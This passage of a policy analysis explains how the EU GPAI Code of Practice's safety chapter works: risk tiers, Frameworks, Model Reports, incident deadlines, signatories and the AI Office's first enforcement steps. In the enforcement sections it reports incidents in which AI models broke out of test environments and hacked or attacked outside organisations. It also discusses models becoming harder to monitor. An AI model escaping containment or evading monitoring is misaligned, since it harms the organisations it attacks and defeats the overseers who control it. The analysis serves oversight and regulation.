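The gap is more troubling for the similar-model shortcut, which relies partly on lightweight benchmarks. If a benchmark has no questions about evading oversight, equal scores can't show whether two models are equally good at it. The chapter specifies "relevant" benchmarks, so a company that wants to use the shortcut for loss of control will need more specialised tests.

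The chapter doesn't specify whether a company should judge a risk by the average of its results or by the worst one. For dangerous capabilities, the worst result is usually the better guide, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

There is still a good case for leaving companies some freedom. A fixed score on a named test would soon be out of date, and companies could train their models to stay just below it. The chairs removed many of the numerical indicators from the third draft for a similar reason, describing them as "vulnerable to specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. One indicator had counted the engineering hours spent on elicitation, which they concluded did not suit the size or structure of many providers. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods becomes more demanding as the science improves, without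 anyone having to amend the Code.

Companies also know their own models best, and a company that has to justify its own risk tiers can reveal more than one that only has to meet a number set by someone else. Hugging Face criticised the choice of compulsory risks but welcomed the third draft's acceptance criteria for making release decisions more transparent.

These arguments are stronger for the choice of tests than for the choice of tiers. Methods should change as models do, but the amount of harm the public should tolerate doesn't depend on which company built the model. The AI Office could publish reference tiers for the four specified risks and let companies depart from them if they give reasons. This would leave companies free to choose their methods while making it easier to spot an unusually lenient limit. Since Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's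 guidance, the Office could do this without amending the text.

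## Frameworks, Model Reports and how the AI Office uses them

A company tells the AI Office about its tiers, and how it has used them, in two documents. The Framework covers all the company's models, and the Model Report explains why the company went ahead with a particular model. The first draft of the Code placed neither document under Working Group 2's heading. It put the Framework outside the group headings and the Model Report under technical mitigation.

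### The company's standing rules

The Framework contains the company's risk tiers and the safeguards and forecasts that go with them. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues also requires the company to set the trigger points for its lighter tests, allocate responsibility for managing risk and explain how it will update the Framework. If outsiders, including governments, have a say in whether the company develops or releases a model, the Framework must describe how.

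Much of a Framework can be high-level, so the AI Office usually won't be able to tell from it alone whether a given model should pass. The Framework is more useful for comparing what a company said it would do with what it later does. A company that has described what it will do at a certain risk tier will find it harder to defend doing less once a model reaches that tier.

In the yearly Framework assessment, the company must consider its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, and record any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. If it finds a risk of further departures, it must write a plan to prevent them. Every update needs a changelog, and the company must send the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it internally. It can still relax a tier, but it must tell the AI Office how and why.

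### What goes into a Model Report

A Model Report begins with how the company built the model, how it differs from earlier ones and how people are likely to use it, including any use in developing or supervising other AI models. The company must also provide the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and the principles it wants the model to follow.

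The central part of a Model Report is the company's justification for proceeding. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For example, a company might write that its justification on cyber offence depends on nobody finding a cheap way to make the model much better at hacking. If someone publishes such a method, the company has to update the report. It can't easily argue that the method is irrelevant, because it named the condition itself.

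The company must then provide all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much safety depends on the safeguards working.

Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can use these to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because of a fault in the test, such as a software tool crashing. Five samples are enough to catch common faults but not rare ones. A fault that affects 20% of test runs has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five samples (1 − 0.8⁵). For a fault that affects 2% of runs, the chance is about 10%, and the AI Office would need around 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.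 The AI Office can ask for more samples, and will need to do so to detect rare but dangerous behaviour.

The company must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluator, it has to show which exception applied.

Finally, the company outlines in the report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and describes anything that could change how companies need to manage risk. One example in the chapter is a model whose chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, has become harder for people to read.

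### A calendar for one model

Suppose a company places one of its most capable models on the EU market on 1 March 2027. Its main dates would be:

| Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Have its Framework confirmed, at least two weeks before release |
| 22 February 2027 | Give the AI Office the Framework, if it confirmed it on 15 February |
| 1 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
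| 22 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the full Model Report, if it used the 15-business-day delay |
| 1 September 2027 | Provide an updated Model Report, counting six months from release |
| 1 March 2028 | Carry out a Framework assessment, if nothing has required one sooner |

The first date can be earlier, because a company must also confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. If it notified the Commission on 4 January, the deadline would be 1 February.

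The company can postpone the full Model Report only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the evaluation results or the outside evaluators' reports, so for up to three weeks after release, the AI Office may have the company's argument without most of the evidence for it. Companies don't have to hold back a finished model because of paperwork, but the arrangement is weak for a model that advances the frontier, where early scrutiny is most valuable.

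Even without a delay, the company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. The AI Office may receive it on the day of release.

Only a company's most capable models need the six-monthly Model Report update. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

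Despite these exceptions, the company must update the report within a reasonable time once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. If the cause is a change the company is making, such as giving the model access to new tools, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail where their size requires it.

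### Responsibilities, incidents and publication

Commitment 8 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. In one arrangement that the chapter presumes to be sufficient, a board committee oversees risk management, and executives such as the head of research manage the risks. A chief risk officer who doesn't also run research or product development supports and monitors the executives' work, and internal audit provides the assurance.

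This separation is meant to prevent the people who want to release a model from being the only ones who judge its safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Commitment using legal analysis and best practice from other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. These are recommendations, and the chapter still allows companies to fit the arrangement to their own structure.

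Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's parameters.
- **10 days:** a person's death.
- **15 days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

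The time limit runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only suspects that involvement is reasonably likely. The chapter allows for exceptional circumstances. The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

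The public learns much less than the AI Office. Under Commitment 10, a company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. Since the company is the first to judge what is necessary, outside researchers can't count on seeing enough to check its reasoning. The company must keep more detailed documentation for the AI Office for at least 10 years after release, or until at least March 2037 in the example.

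### Who signed and how their policies compare

The European Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate in August 2025. The Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter has little practical effect for now on signatories that have no model with systemic risk.

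Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. In July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

Several signatories had published safety policies before the Code appeared. These policies shared the Code's basic design, in which a company defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires, but they covered fewer risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracked persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, but none for manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework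 in September 2025, two months after the Code was published.

A Signatory needs tiers for all four specified risks, so the 2025 policies of OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have been enough on their own. The companies could revise them or write a separate Framework for the AI Office, so a company's public policy may differ from what it has promised the regulator.

### The first months of enforcement

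The Commission couldn't enforce the general-purpose AI rules for the first year after they began to apply. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside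 safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. She didn't name the companies, but said some had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

These topics closely match parts of the Model Report, so a Signatory with a good report should already have many of the answers. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

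The first requests came weeks after a series of incidents at major AI labs. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Another case followed in September, when Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

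OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked too about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A Model Report should already cover a model becoming harder to monitor where this affects how well safeguards work, and the chapter gives the example of a less readable chain of thought.

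In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have argued that it therefore doesn't cover the test incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The chapter's recitals give this view some support because they include development before release in the model's lifecycle. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so if Article 55 doesn't cover a test, the Commission can't use the Code to fine a company for it.

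A serious incident can be grounds for updating the Model Report on a model already on the market, whether the incident involved that model or a similar one. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, the company may have to reconsider its case for a similar model that it already sells. The AI Office could also ask whether the company had done so, and would not have to settle whether the test itself was exempt.

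The Commission is also preparing for long cases with draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to ten years in total (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Review, staffing and the pace of enforcement

In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to review the Code regularly and to give the AI Office's AI Safety unit 100 staff. So far, the Commission has done more to help companies apply the Code than to revise it. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce that works towards applying the Code consistently, and the October report on Commitment 8 has the same purpose. The Commission's website still has the version published on 10 July 2025. Since then, AI agents have broken out of test environments at several companies, which seems a good reason to review at least the provisions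 on containing a model before release.

The Commission's staffing is well short of the request. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament before the enforcement powers took effect that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI Safety unit. She added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

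The Commission also appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On 9 October, it convened a special meeting of the panel on loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser for model testing and tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The panel can help the AI Office interpret difficult evidence, but most of its members have jobs elsewhere, so it can't replace full-time staff who read Model Reports and repeat tests.

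In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations working on AI policy and safety, urged EU leaders in November to ensure full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

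The Commission had already defended its approach in September, when a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He told providers to "get their house in order".

The criticism of the pace is the weaker of the two. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers, and a formal case based on incomplete evidence could fail in court. The criticism about verification is harder to answer, because a threat of recall is credible only if the Commission can show that a company's account of its model is wrong. The AI Office has the powers to do this, since it can request more test samples and evaluate models itself. But with around 40 people in the unit, it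 could probably examine only a few Model Reports this closely, not every report and update it receives.
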